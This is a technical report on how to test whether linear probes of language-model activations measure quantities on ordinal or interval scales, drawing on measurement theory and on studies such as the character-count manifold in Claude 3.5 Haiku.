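Researchers usually measure order by the rank correlation between a probe's readings and the labels. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.94 for linear readouts from models that process both images and text. These readouts have a separate set of weights for each level, and they cannot output a level that was absent from training. The scores therefore show that the levels can be decoded, but they don't show that a single direction puts them in order.

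Rank correlation can also be high when a probe detects only one boundary. Suppose half of all tokens have depth 0, and the rest are spread evenly over depths 1 to 10. A probe that outputs 0 at depth 0 and 1 at every other depth has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true depth. If all eleven depths are equally common, the same probe scores 0.50. Weighting each value equally is therefore safer than weighting each token equally.

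For more detail, we can check whether the larger value in each pair gets the higher reading, then group the results by how far apart the values are. Adjacent pairs are the hardest. People and animals also compare distant items more easily than close ones, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* tested for this effect in small transformers that had to learn a hidden order of 10 to 20 items from comparisons between neighbours. The models' confidence on distant pairs, all unseen in training, rose with the distance between the items.

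A probe can compare two depths more accurately the further apart they are without ordering all the depths. The table compares two imaginary probes for depths 0 to 10. The zero detector can tell depth 0 from the others but guesses between any two other depths. The noisy scale outputs the true depth plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2.

| Distance between depths | Zero detector, all pairs | Zero detector, pairs without 0 | Noisy scale |
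|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 64% |
| 5 | 58% | 50% | 96% |
| 9 | 75% | 50% | over 99% |

The zero detector's accuracy rises with distance because there are fewer pairs at greater distances, so the one pair that includes depth 0 makes up a larger share. Removing depth 0 shows that the detector can't order the other depths. Whenever one value stands apart from the rest, researchers should repeat their tests of order without it.

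### A separate detector for each value

A linear probe can also decode a quantity perfectly when no single coordinate of the activations rises steadily with it. For example, five coordinates might each equal 1 for one of the values 1 to 5 and 0 for the others, so that the activation for 3 is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). A probe with the weights (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) then returns the correct value every time, and R² is 1. The order comes from the probe's weights, because each coordinate only detects a single value.

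Testing on held-out values reveals a code that gives each value its own coordinate. If the values run from 1 to 5 and 4 is missing from the training data, the fourth coordinate is always 0 during training and the probe gives it no weight. When a 4 appears in the test, the probe returns 2.75, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 5.

Overlapping detectors are harder to identify. Suppose each coordinate equals 1 for its own value and 0.5 for the two adjacent values. If we again leave out 4 and choose the smallest weights that fit the other values exactly, the probe predicts 4.14 for 4, because 4 partly activates the detectors for 3 and 5. This code passes the interpolation test but fails on extrapolation. A value three or more steps above the training range activates only detectors that were inactive during training, so the probe outputs only its constant term.

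Overlapping detectors contain information about order, because neighbouring values produce similar activations. But this order follows the sequence of detectors, and the activations do not move steadily along any single direction as the value increases.

### One direction for every cut

We can test for a single direction by splitting the ordered variable into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the depth is above 0 or above 1. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) explains a similar method for human ratings, the cumulative link model, which assumes a hidden continuous variable and a set of cutpoints that divide it into ratings. If 10% of people choose the lowest rating and 15% choose the next, the first two cutpoints on a standard normal scale are −1.28 and −0.67. A scale with K ratings has K − 1 cutpoints, and the gaps between them can differ, so the model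 doesn't assume that the ratings are evenly spaced.

Applied to a probe, the model is

P(label ≤ k) = F(τₖ − w·h)

where τₖ is the cutpoint above level k and F converts a position on the hidden scale into a probability. Every cut has its own τₖ, but all of them share the direction w. To test that assumption, we fit a separate probe for each cut and compare their weight vectors. If one axis carries the order, the vectors should point in nearly the same direction.

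The weight vectors for nearby cuts will agree to some extent regardless, because "above 5" and "above 6" give most inputs the same label. Even with ten separate detectors, one for each value, the weight vectors for these two cuts have a cosine of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The cosine for "above 1" and "above 9" is only 0.11, so comparing distant cuts is more informative.

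A better test is to compare a probe's readings for values on the same side of its cutoff. If a probe is trained to detect values above 3, every value from 4 to 10 has the same label, so the labels cannot be the reason if the readings still rise over that range. If the model had a separate detector for each value, the readings would be the same for every value above 3.

The table shows what each test should find for three ways of encoding a quantity.

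| Test | One axis | Overlapping detectors | Zero against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out values inside the range | In order | In order | No order above zero |
| Held-out values far outside the range | In order | All readings equal | No order |
| Adjacent pairs, without zero | Better than chance | Better than chance | Chance |
| "Above 3" probe on values 4 to 10 | Readings rise | Readings flat | No order |

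I would call a quantity ordered if the probe puts held-out values inside the training range in the right order, orders adjacent pairs better than chance when the extreme values are excluded, and both results hold under a control for surface features. To say that the quantity lies along one axis, I would also require the tests on values outside that range and on one side of a cut.

### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

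The best-studied real case resembles the overlapping detectors. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model must track the number of characters in the current line, although it receives only tokens. A linear probe predicted this count with an R² of 0.985 after the model's second layer, but the model's representations of the counts lie along a curve, like those of the years that Karkada and colleagues studied.

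Gurnee and colleagues found ten features, each active over a range of character counts. One responded between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. They compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models.

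Gurnee and colleagues also computed a centroid for each count from 1 to 150. The centroids form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, but as the gap between counts grows, their vectors become negatively related and then positively related again. The counts are clearly in order along the curve, even though the similarity between their activations does not fall steadily as the gap grows.

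Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a curve suits the task better than a straight line. First, to keep 150 counts distinguishable along a straight line, a model would need very long vectors or very small gaps between counts. Second, a curve can be rotated. Some of the model's attention heads, which move information between token positions, rotate the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for the line width. The match is strongest when the count is slightly below the width, which indicates that the line of text is nearly full.

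The curve also affects the model's output. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for a different count, they changed whether the model started a new line. So Claude 3.5 Haiku uses an ordered representation of character count that does not lie along one axis.

### Bracket depth and three other tasks

Bassi and Tomar looked for the same kind of structure in four other tasks: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the position of a cell in a table, and the size of numbers in text. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, using 4,000 training tokens and 1,000 test tokens for each task. They used logistic classifiers as probes for the first three tasks and a ridge probe for number size.

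They also computed a centroid for each value and counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance among the centroids. The first principal component is the direction in which a set of points varies most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. For the Gemma models, they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Among the top 20 features for each task, they counted those whose average activation rose or fell steadily with the quantity.

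| Quantity | Values | Best test score, by model | Components for 90% of variance | Steady features, Gemma-2-2B / 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53–57% | 1 | 4 / 5 |
| Table column | 0–8 | 98–100% | 1 | not listed |
| Table row | 0–14 | 75–82% | 1–4 | 2 / 1 |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 94–95% | 2–3 | 4 / 4 |
| Number size | 0–8 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 | 0 / 0 |

The probes decoded number size moderately well, but none of the top features rose or fell steadily with it, so a probe's score can reveal little about order. Bassi and Tomar also measured how attention heads rearrange the centroids. In Qwen3-4B, some heads rearranged them strongly for both indentation and number size. Along the main direction of the rearranged centroids, the rank correlation with the true value was at least 0.77 for indentation and at most 0.23 for number size. The indentation figure is weaker evidence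 than it looks, because a random arrangement of only six levels would reach 0.77 about one time in ten when the sign is ignored.

The bracket probes were at least 99% accurate on their training data but only 53–57% accurate on test data, where guessing among eleven equally common depths would give 9%. Bassi and Tomar suggest that the probes learned to associate particular bracket tokens with particular depths, and that these associations did not hold for new tokens. Half of the bracket samples were synthetic, and these mistakenly always closed with a round bracket, whatever bracket had opened them.

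Higher accuracy would not have shown that the model represents depth on an ordered scale, because a logistic classifier treats depths as unordered categories. Mistaking depth 5 for depth 6 counts the same as mistaking it for depth 0. The main evidence for an ordered scale is that the first principal component of the centroids explains over 90% of their variance at middle and late layers. Bassi and Tomar see this as replicating the curve for character counts. But they also report that in Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 has its own direction while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical.

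The share of variance on the first component cannot be evidence of order, because it does not depend on which centroid belongs to which depth. If we swapped the labels for depths 3 and 9, the share would be exactly the same. A single outlier is also enough to produce a high share. Suppose the centroids for depths 1 to 10 are scattered at random around a point, at a typical distance of 1, and the centroid for depth 0 is 10 units away from that point. The first component then holds at least

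1 / (1 + 11 × 1²/10²) = 90%

of the variance, although the ten other depths are in no order at all. The comparison with character counts also points the other way. Those centroids needed six components because the curve bends so much, whereas one component is what we would expect from a straight line or a lone outlier.

Bassi and Tomar also report that the bracket structure is already present at the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector before any attention head has acted. At that stage an activation depends only on its own token. In "(a(b(c)))", the same closing character occurs at three different depths, but its embedding is the same each time. Any difference between the centroids at this layer must come from how often each token occurs at each depth. This makes token identity a serious confound, and the first control would be to shuffle depths among identical tokens.

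Some evidence does favour an ordering beyond zero. One feature in Gemma-2-2B rises steadily with depth, and another peaks at the greatest depth. Centroids that are nearly identical could also still differ slightly in the right order. Bassi and Tomar replaced the activation's components along the top three centroid directions with those from a token at another depth, and probe accuracy in Gemma-2-2B fell from 50% to 15%. Replacing the components along three random directions had almost no effect. The information about depth is therefore concentrated in the top three centroid directions, but it might still be mostly about whether the depth is zero.

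I think the bracket results mainly show a difference between depth 0 and the other depths. The other depths may also be ordered, but the results don't establish that. Repeating the pair comparisons without depth 0, on held-out depths, would test this directly.

### Language proficiency in new datasets

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) held out whole datasets instead of values. They collected 6,049 texts by language learners from nine datasets in seven languages. Each text had a grade on the Common European Framework, from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced), with C1 and C2 merged. They fitted five types of probe to seven models that turn texts into vectors.

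One of the five was an ordinal regression with a single direction and adjustable cutpoints, like the cumulative link model. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the ordinal regression's best score on familiar datasets was 0.696, compared with 0.672 for ordinary linear regression and 0.703 for a logistic probe with separate weights for each level. Allowing uneven spacing between levels helped a little, and allowing more than one direction added almost nothing.

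These scores are quadratic weighted kappas, where 1 means perfect agreement with the human grades and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The penalty for an error grows with the square of the number of levels between the prediction and the grade. As a baseline, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan predicted grades from three surface features: text length, average sentence length and average word length.

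| Test data | Average of all probes | Surface features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the training datasets | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
| A dataset left out of training | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

On datasets left out of training, the probes lost most of their advantage over three simple measures of length. This may be because language and grade are correlated in the datasets. About three quarters of the A1 texts are in Portuguese, and 96% of the Italian texts are A2 or B1, so a probe that recognises the language can narrow down the grade without assessing the writing. A probe can use the topic in the same way, because exams often set different questions for learners at different levels.

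This is strong evidence that the probe does not read proficiency in a way that works across datasets, but weaker evidence that it fails to order the texts within each one. Some datasets average the judgements of three raters, one converts a crowd's pairwise comparisons into grades, and another uses the level of the learner's course, so a text graded B1 in one dataset might be graded B2 in another. If a probe graded every text in a new dataset one level too high, its kappa would fall even though it ordered the texts perfectly. Rank correlation within each left-out dataset would distinguish a shift in the cutpoints from a loss of order.

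## Testing for equal intervals

After establishing order, a researcher can test whether equal differences in the quantity match equal differences in the model's representation. A high R² does not show that they do, as in the example of the cubed outputs, and even a perfect score may not show it.

### Why a good fit leaves the spacing open

A linear probe can reach a high R² even when a model does not space numbers at equal intervals. If a model placed the whole numbers from 1 to 10 along a line according to their logarithms, the step from 1 to 2 would be 6.6 times as long as the step from 9 to 10. A linear probe trained on the numbers themselves would still reach an R² of 0.91, because the correlation between the numbers and their logarithms is 0.95. If the model placed them according to their squares, R² would be 0.95.

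The errors are more informative than the score. In the logarithmic case, the probe's output is −0.4 for 1, 5.0 for 4 and 8.6 for 10, so it is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. Plotting the average error against the true value would show this pattern.

When the centroids lie on a straight line, a perfect fit does settle the spacing. We can then write the centroid for value i as a + sᵢd, where a is a point on the line, d is the line's direction and sᵢ is a position along it. The output of a linear probe is

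w·(a + sᵢd) + b = (w·d)sᵢ + (w·a + b)

Every linear probe therefore returns the same positions, multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. Different weights can change the unit, the zero and the sign, but not the relative sizes of the gaps. If one probe fits x perfectly, no other probe can fit log x perfectly.

If activations lie on a curve, a linear probe's outputs may not preserve equal intervals, even when the probe fits its target perfectly. Suppose the activation for each value x is h = (x, x²). A probe with weights (1, 0) returns x, and one with weights (0, 1) returns x². Each fits its own target with an R² of 1, and both put positive numbers in the right order. For the values 1 to 4, the gaps between outputs are 1, 1 and 1 for the first probe and 3, 5 and 7 for the second.

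Suppose k centroids span r dimensions, meaning that it takes r independent directions to get from one centroid to all the others. The sets of labels that a linear probe can fit exactly then have r + 1 free parameters. Two of these only set the unit and the zero, and the other r − 1 change the spacing. For centroids on a line, r = 1, so the relative spacing is fixed. The curve (x, x²) has r = 2, so one parameter can change the spacing. When r reaches k − 1, there are as many free parameters as labels, so any labels fit, as with the eleven bracket depths in ten dimensions.

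Six dimensions were needed to capture 95% of the variance in Claude 3.5 Haiku's centroids for character counts. Even if we ignore the remaining 5%, that leaves five free parameters, so we cannot conclude from the probe's R² of 0.985 that the model spaces the counts evenly.

Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, separates the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of building a procedure to estimate its magnitude. He argues that psychologists adopted a definition of measurement that drew attention away from the scientific task. Fitting a probe is an instrumental task, and the tests below are part of the scientific one.

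### Comparing rival targets

The simplest test is to train separate probes on several versions of the label, such as x, log x, √x and the rank of x, and see which probe best predicts held-out values.

Suppose a model places 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 at equal steps along a line, and we train linear probes on 1, 4 and 16. A probe for log₂ x predicts the correct values for the held-out numbers, 2 and 8. A probe for x predicts 3.25 for 2 and 10.75 for 8.

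In this example, though, rank would fit just as well as the logarithm, because the ranks of successive powers of two are also evenly spaced. Consecutive whole numbers don't separate rank from raw value, because both are evenly spaced. To distinguish rank, logarithm and raw value, the researcher needs irregularly spaced values such as 1, 2, 5, 40 and 50.

Comparing the R² values directly can mislead, because each target has its own variance. When a few numbers are very large, they dominate the R² for x but not the one for log x. One remedy is to reverse the regression and predict the activations from the label. For each candidate scale g, we fit

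h(x) ≈ a + g(x)d

and compare the errors on held-out centroids, which are now in the same units for every g. Reversing the regression also removes the freedom that a curve gives to a probe, because a single g has to account for every coordinate. With h = (x, x²), ordinary probes for x and x² tie at a perfect score. In the reversed regression, each target fits one coordinate and misses part of the other, which shows that neither gives a complete description.

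A study must fit more than one target to show that one scale describes the model's spacing better than another. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained probes on the base-2 logarithm of numbers in Mistral-7B. R² exceeded 0.998 on a dataset that mixes decimal and scientific notation, which shows only that the logarithm can be decoded very accurately.

### Comparing steps between centroids

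A stricter test compares the shifts between centroids. If the model spaces a quantity evenly along a line, the centroid should shift by the same vector from 10 to 20 as from 50 to 60. The curve h = (x, x²) fails this test because the step from x to x + 1 is (1, 2x + 1), which changes with x.

Noise can distort this test because neighbouring steps share a centroid. That centroid is the end of one step and the start of the next, so an error in it pushes the two steps in opposite directions. If the centroids differed only by random noise, the cosine between neighbouring steps would average about −0.5. The cosine between steps with no shared centroid would average about 0, so those steps make a fairer comparison.

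Real centroids also differ in ways unrelated to the quantity, so researchers may prefer to compare them along a single direction. That direction should not come from a probe trained on evenly spaced labels, because the training would favour even spacing. Researchers can instead calibrate the direction at two values, as they would a thermometer, and check where the values in between fall.

The result can depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose again that h = (x, x²), and we project the centroid for 3 at a right angle onto the line through the centroids for 1 and 5. The reading is 2.35. If we first divide the second coordinate by 10, which loses no information, the reading becomes 2.82. If the centroids lay on a straight line, this rescaling would not change the reading.

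The choice of coordinates can matter a great deal. In Gemma 3, one coordinate accounts for a large share of the activation variance. *Don't Ask* reports that unless each coordinate is rescaled, the separation between the two contrasting instructions collapses or even changes sign over ranges of layers.

### Distances and the choice of metric

Researchers can also compare the distances between all pairs of centroids with the distances that a candidate scale predicts, which requires no probe. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) made such comparisons for numbers in six language models. As a control, it assigned 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket", to the values 4 to 20, and predicted that the distance between two words would grow with the difference in their ranks. Because the values are consecutive, this control cannot distinguish a scale of ranks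 from a scale of values.

Straight-line distances are not additive on a curve, so some researchers measure along the curve by adding up many short steps. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether such distances are proportional to differences in the quantity. They were not for the years 1900 to 1999, where more recent years appeared further apart. Other quantities gave better matches, but the activations usually had to be projected into a few dimensions first, and the researcher must justify that choice too.

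No spacing along a single line can preserve all the intervals of a cyclical quantity. December is as close to January as January is to February, but on a line that starts with January, December is eleven steps away. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* found the cleanest linear order for adjectives of size, followed by digits and then months.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares distances between activations with distances between the model's outputs, which reduces the dependence on a researcher's labels. It uses ordinary Euclidean distance for the activations and Hellinger distance for the output probabilities:

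H(p, q) = √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ))

Under this measure, raising the probability of one of two answers from 0.9 to 1 counts 3.2 times as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. Under the plain difference in probability, the two changes are equal. So a path whose outputs are evenly spaced under one measure can have unevenly spaced outputs under the other.

Some properties don't depend on a metric. If three centroids lie on a line and the second divides the segment between the other two in the ratio 2:3, both facts remain true after any invertible linear map of the activations. But real centroids lie only approximately on a line, and a map that stretches the space across that line can make a small deviation large. One solution is to measure distance in units of the scatter among activations that share a value, because the map stretches that scatter too.

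Gustav Fechner used a similar unit in 1860. He counted "just noticeable differences", the smallest changes in a stimulus that people can reliably detect, and treated them all as equal. Suppose people notice any 10% increase in intensity. It then takes about seven steps to get from 10 to 20 and another seven to get from 20 to 40, so the scale is logarithmic. Luce and Suppes object that Fechner gave no empirical justification for treating these steps as equal. They also report that people's judgements of a stimulus vary about three times as much when it is one of seven possibilities as when it is one of two. Scatter among activations could likewise vary with the choice of prompts. Distance in units of scatter measures how easily a probe can distinguish two values, but doesn't establish that equally distinguishable values are equally far apart.

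### Putting differences in order

We don't need to choose a unit of distance if we know which of two differences is larger. *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (Suppes and Winet, 1955) gives the conditions under which such comparisons are enough for an interval scale.

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Ordered items | We can compare any two items, and the comparisons are transitive |
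| Ordered differences | The same holds for differences between items |
| Symmetry | The difference between x and y equals the difference between y and x |
| Substitution | Items of equal rank can replace each other in any comparison |
| Part and whole | If y lies between x and z, the difference x–y is smaller than x–z |
| Addition | If y lies between x and z, w lies between u and v, x–y is no larger than u–w, and y–z is no larger than w–v, then x–z is no larger than u–v |
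| Midpoints | Any two items have another item halfway between them |
| Marking off | If x–y is smaller than u–v, some t between u and v makes u–t at least as large as x–y |
| No infinite differences | A finite number of equal steps, each no larger than x–y, can fill any larger difference |

If all of these hold, there is a function φ that gives larger numbers to higher items and satisfies

|φ(x) − φ(y)| ≤ |φ(z) − φ(w)| exactly when the difference x–y is no larger than z–w

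Any other function that does the same equals aφ + c for some positive a, so φ is an interval scale.

The addition axiom is the most useful one to test. Suppose we ask a model which of two periods is longer. It picks 1800–1850 over 1900–1940, and 1850–1900 over 1940–1980, but then picks 1900–1980 over 1800–1900. No assignment of numbers to these years can fit all three answers.

Suppes and Winet imagined asking people how much money they would pay to exchange one good for another. They needed to assume only that people pay more for larger differences in utility, not that payment is proportional to the difference. The same reasoning applies to activations. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the distance between the vectors for two years always grows with the gap between the years, though not in proportion to it. Ranking pairs of years by distance would therefore rank them correctly by gap,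 and we could recover an evenly spaced scale from that ranking. The method fails where distance stops growing with the gap, as it may for widely separated character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Stretching the coordinates can also change the ranking.

No finite set of distinct items can satisfy the midpoint axiom, because each midpoint requires further midpoints on either side. For finite data, Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, emphasises a different question: whether a set of simultaneous inequalities has a solution. Suppose four items have successive gaps g₁, g₂ and g₃, and we observe that

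g₁ > g₂ > g₃ and g₁ < g₂ + g₃

Gaps of 4, 3 and 2 and gaps of 10, 9 and 8 both satisfy these conditions, so the observations don't determine a single spacing. They do imply that the first gap is larger than the second but less than twice as large.

### Double cancellation

Some quantities, such as language proficiency, have no agreed unit and no obvious way to compare differences. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan had to convert proficiency grades into numbers for some of their probes, but the grades only rank the writers.

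Conjoint measurement, which the economist Gérard Debreu developed in 1960 and Duncan Luce and John Tukey developed independently in 1964, can obtain a scale from the joint effect of two factors. Suppose we write texts at three levels of grammar and three levels of vocabulary, and a model compares the nine combinations for overall proficiency. We want to know whether we can give each level a number so that the sum of the two numbers always puts the texts in the model's order:

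(a, x) ≽ (b, y) exactly when f(a) + g(x) ≥ f(b) + g(y)

Here a and b are levels of grammar, x and y are levels of vocabulary, and ≽ means "at least as proficient as".

The first condition is independence. Better grammar must raise the ranking at every level of vocabulary, and better vocabulary must raise it at every level of grammar. The second is double cancellation:

if (a, y) ≽ (b, x) and (b, z) ≽ (c, y), then (a, z) ≽ (c, x)

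An additive scale has to satisfy this condition. The two premises mean that f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x) and f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y). When we add the inequalities, f(b) and g(y) cancel, leaving f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x).

The table shows an imaginary ranking, where 1 is the least proficient text and 9 the most.

| | Vocabulary 1 | Vocabulary 2 | Vocabulary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
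| Grammar 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Grammar 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds, but double cancellation fails. Grammar 1 with vocabulary 2 ranks higher than grammar 2 with vocabulary 1 (3 against 2), and grammar 2 with vocabulary 3 ranks higher than grammar 3 with vocabulary 2 (8 against 7). Grammar 1 with vocabulary 3 should then rank higher than grammar 3 with vocabulary 1, but it ranks lower (4 against 5), so no additive scale fits this table.

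If we swap the 4 and the 5, an additive scale exists. For example, we can give the grammar levels the values 0, 4 and 6, and the vocabulary levels 0, 5 and 8. The nine sums, from lowest to highest, are 0, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12 and 14, and their order matches the ranking.

We can also use the corrected table to compare the sizes of the two grammar steps, even though it only ranks whole texts. From grammar 1 and vocabulary 2, improving the vocabulary gives rank 5 and improving the grammar gives rank 6, so the second vocabulary step is smaller than the first grammar step. From grammar 2 and vocabulary 2, improving the grammar gives rank 7 and improving the vocabulary gives rank 8, so the second grammar step is smaller than the second vocabulary step. The second grammar step is therefore smaller than the first.

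We can't tell from the table how much smaller the second step is. Finer levels would narrow the range of possible answers, and Luce and Suppes explain that the values form an interval scale if the levels are dense enough. They also note that a multiplicative scale fits whenever an additive one does, because taking exponentials turns sums into products. So the spacing is unique only once we have decided that the factors add.

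Using a probe's readings instead of the model's comparisons would make the test much weaker. If grammar and vocabulary each add their own vector to the activation, every linear probe gives an additive table, even one with random weights. Passing would show that the two factors combine additively in the activations, but not that the probe measures proficiency.

### What a meaningful zero would need

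Even an established interval scale doesn't justify saying that one text is twice as proficient as another. That requires a zero that isn't arbitrary. Luce and Suppes give the example of age, which starts at birth, and some theories of utility use the status quo as zero. A probe's zero usually has no such basis. If we add 100 to every training label, ridge regression raises the constant b by 100 and leaves the weights unchanged, so the probe outputs zero for different activations. For a probe of numerical size, a meaningful zero would have to behave like the number zero, for instance by leaving another number unchanged when the model adds the two.

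### Noise and small tables

Real data rarely satisfy these axioms exactly, because a single wrong comparison can violate one. Researchers therefore usually assume a hidden scale with random error, as in the cumulative link model from the previous section. However, the spacing that model finds depends on the assumed error distribution. If 10% of ratings fall in the lowest category, 15% in the next and 25% in the third, three common choices of distribution give three different spacings for the first three cutpoints.

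| Assumed errors | First gap | Second gap | First gap ÷ second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Logistic | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Skewed (extreme value) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.14 |

Michell (2004) made this objection to item response models, which explain test answers by a hidden ability and random error. He argued that claims to measure an attribute with these models depend entirely on the assumed form of the errors. He is right about cutpoints fitted to a single set of ratings, which give no evidence of how a model spaces a quantity.

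Unlike people in psychology experiments, neural networks are not affected by fatigue or practice when they are tested repeatedly. Researchers can therefore run a model on thousands of texts that differ only in the factors of interest and average away much of the error. They can then count how often the axioms fail and compare that rate with the rate in simulations of an additive scale with the same amount of noise.

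A table can also pass double cancellation by chance. There are 42 ways to rank the nine cells of a 3 × 3 table so that the ranks rise along every row and column, and 36 of them satisfy double cancellation. If all 42 rankings were equally likely, a table that had already passed independence would pass double cancellation by chance 86% of the time. In 20 of the 42, the premises of the test never both hold. *Some problems in testing the double cancellation condition in conjoint measurement* (1988) argues that these cases still count as passes, because independence and a single test of double cancellation are together enough to guarantee an additive scale in a 3 × 3 table. They are genuine passes, but one small table is weak evidence. Larger tables, or many small ones built from different texts, are much harder to pass by chance.

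### Michell's rejection of the representational theory

Michell later turned against the theory this report has used so far. In *Representational measurement theory: Is its number up?*, Michell (2021) argues that we measure attributes, such as length, rather than the objects that have them. In his view, measurable attributes already contain the real numbers, so scientists estimate those numbers rather than assign them.

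If he is right, describing a probe as mapping activations to numbers is misleading. We would need to ask whether the model has an internal attribute with quantitative structure, and a probe would either estimate the magnitude of that attribute or fail to. This is a stronger form of the realism described earlier and leaves less room for convention in choosing a scale.

Whether numbers are assigned or discovered changes little about which experiments to run. A table that violates double cancellation counts against an additive quantity in either case. Michell also treats the claim that an attribute is quantitative as a hypothesis that can be false, and he uses conjoint measurement to show how. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing Michell's work, credits the representational theory with turning at least part of the validity of measurement into a scientific question, and complains that psychologists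 have conspicuously failed to address it.

### Scales between ordinal and interval

After the tests above, we often know more than the order but not the exact spacing. In the corrected grammar table, for example, we know that the second step is smaller than the first, but not by how much. Stevens's classification has no category for such a scale.

Larroulet Philippi (2021) argues in *On Measurement Scales* that many real scales, including the Mohs scale, are like this. Mohs believed that the steps between his minerals, apart from the last, were roughly similar, and later measurements largely confirmed this. Treating the scale as purely ordinal ignores this knowledge. According to Larroulet Philippi, a ban on comparing averages makes sense only if researchers are certain that the steps are wildly unequal, or know nothing about them.

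We can sometimes tell which of two averages is higher without knowing the exact size of each step on the scale. Suppose one pair of texts has grammar levels 2 and 2, and another has levels 1 and 3. Averaging the level numbers gives a tie. But because the step from 1 to 2 is larger than the step from 2 to 3, the first pair has the higher average on every scale that fits the table. If levels 1, 2 and 3 have the values 0, 4 and 6, for example, the averages are 4 and 3.

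Suppose that a scale's admissible transformations can move any n values to any other n values in the same order, and that a transformation's effect on any n values determines its effect on all the others. Ratio scales have this property with n = 1 and interval scales with n = 2, which is why two fixed points are enough to calibrate a thermometer. *On the Scales of Measurement* (Narens, 1981) proves that n cannot be greater than 2 on a continuous scale. This might seem to rule out intermediate scales.

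Rizza replies that the theorem rests on assumptions that researchers are free to drop. The theorem requires a continuum of values, so it doesn't apply to bracket depths from 0 to 10. It also requires every admissible transformation to have an admissible inverse. This fails if we know only that the steps never grow, because taking square roots is then admissible but squaring is not. Intermediate scales are therefore legitimate, and they may be the best that many probing studies can establish.

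### How far a scale must bend

When the spacing is uncertain, we can ask how uneven it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, developed this approach for surveys that ask people to rate, for example, their satisfaction with life. They measure the bend in a scale as

C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest possible standard deviation)

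where the gaps between adjacent levels always add up to the same total. C is 0 when all the gaps are equal, and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale.

Suppose a probe sorts two sets of texts into five levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0% | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0% | 3.1 |
| Set B | 30% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 2.9 |

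Set A has the higher mean if the levels are evenly spaced. Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula gives the smallest bend that would remove the difference. With that bend, the four gaps between levels become 0.86, 0.81, 1.14 and 1.19, both means become 2.82, and C is only 0.09. Any further bend in the same direction gives set B the higher mean.

To find out how large a bend is plausible, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom to position the levels of an 11-point scale on a line. In their preferred analysis, the average C was 0.17. They then re-analysed more than 28,000 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 25% of the results changed sign under some plausible bend, compared with about 60% when they allowed any increasing transformation. Relative effect sizes were less robust. For instance, the effects of unemployment and income usually kept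 their signs, but the ratio between them varied widely.

Spacing the numbers 1 to 10 like their squares gives a C of 0.17 by the same measure, and a probe for the raw numbers reached an R² of 0.95 in that case. Logarithmic spacing gives a C of 0.25, and the probe reached an R² of 0.91. A probe can therefore reach an R² above 0.9 even when the spacing is as bent as people's use of survey scales is on average, which was enough to put many published results in doubt.

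We can't assume that a language model distorts a scale as much as people do, but the tests in this section can give a range of plausible spacings. A researcher could keep every spacing that predicts held-out values about as well as the best one and agrees with the observed comparisons of differences, then check the conclusion under each. If set A's texts score higher than set B's under every spacing kept, the researcher can safely report that without knowing the true spacing. To report that one change to a prompt raises the reading twice as much as another, the researcher needs that ratio to hold under every spacing too, which is a much harder condition to meet.

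## Testing whether the model uses the quantity

A probe can recover a quantity that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose two coordinates of an activation both equal a person's year of birth, but later layers multiply the second one by zero. A probe on either coordinate reaches an R² of 1, yet only changes to the first can affect the output. To tell the two apart, we have to edit each coordinate and see whether the output changes.

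We should expect any activation to contain some information the model doesn't use. As Heinzerling and Inui point out, if every prompt produces a different activation, we can in principle extract from the activation anything we can extract from the prompt.

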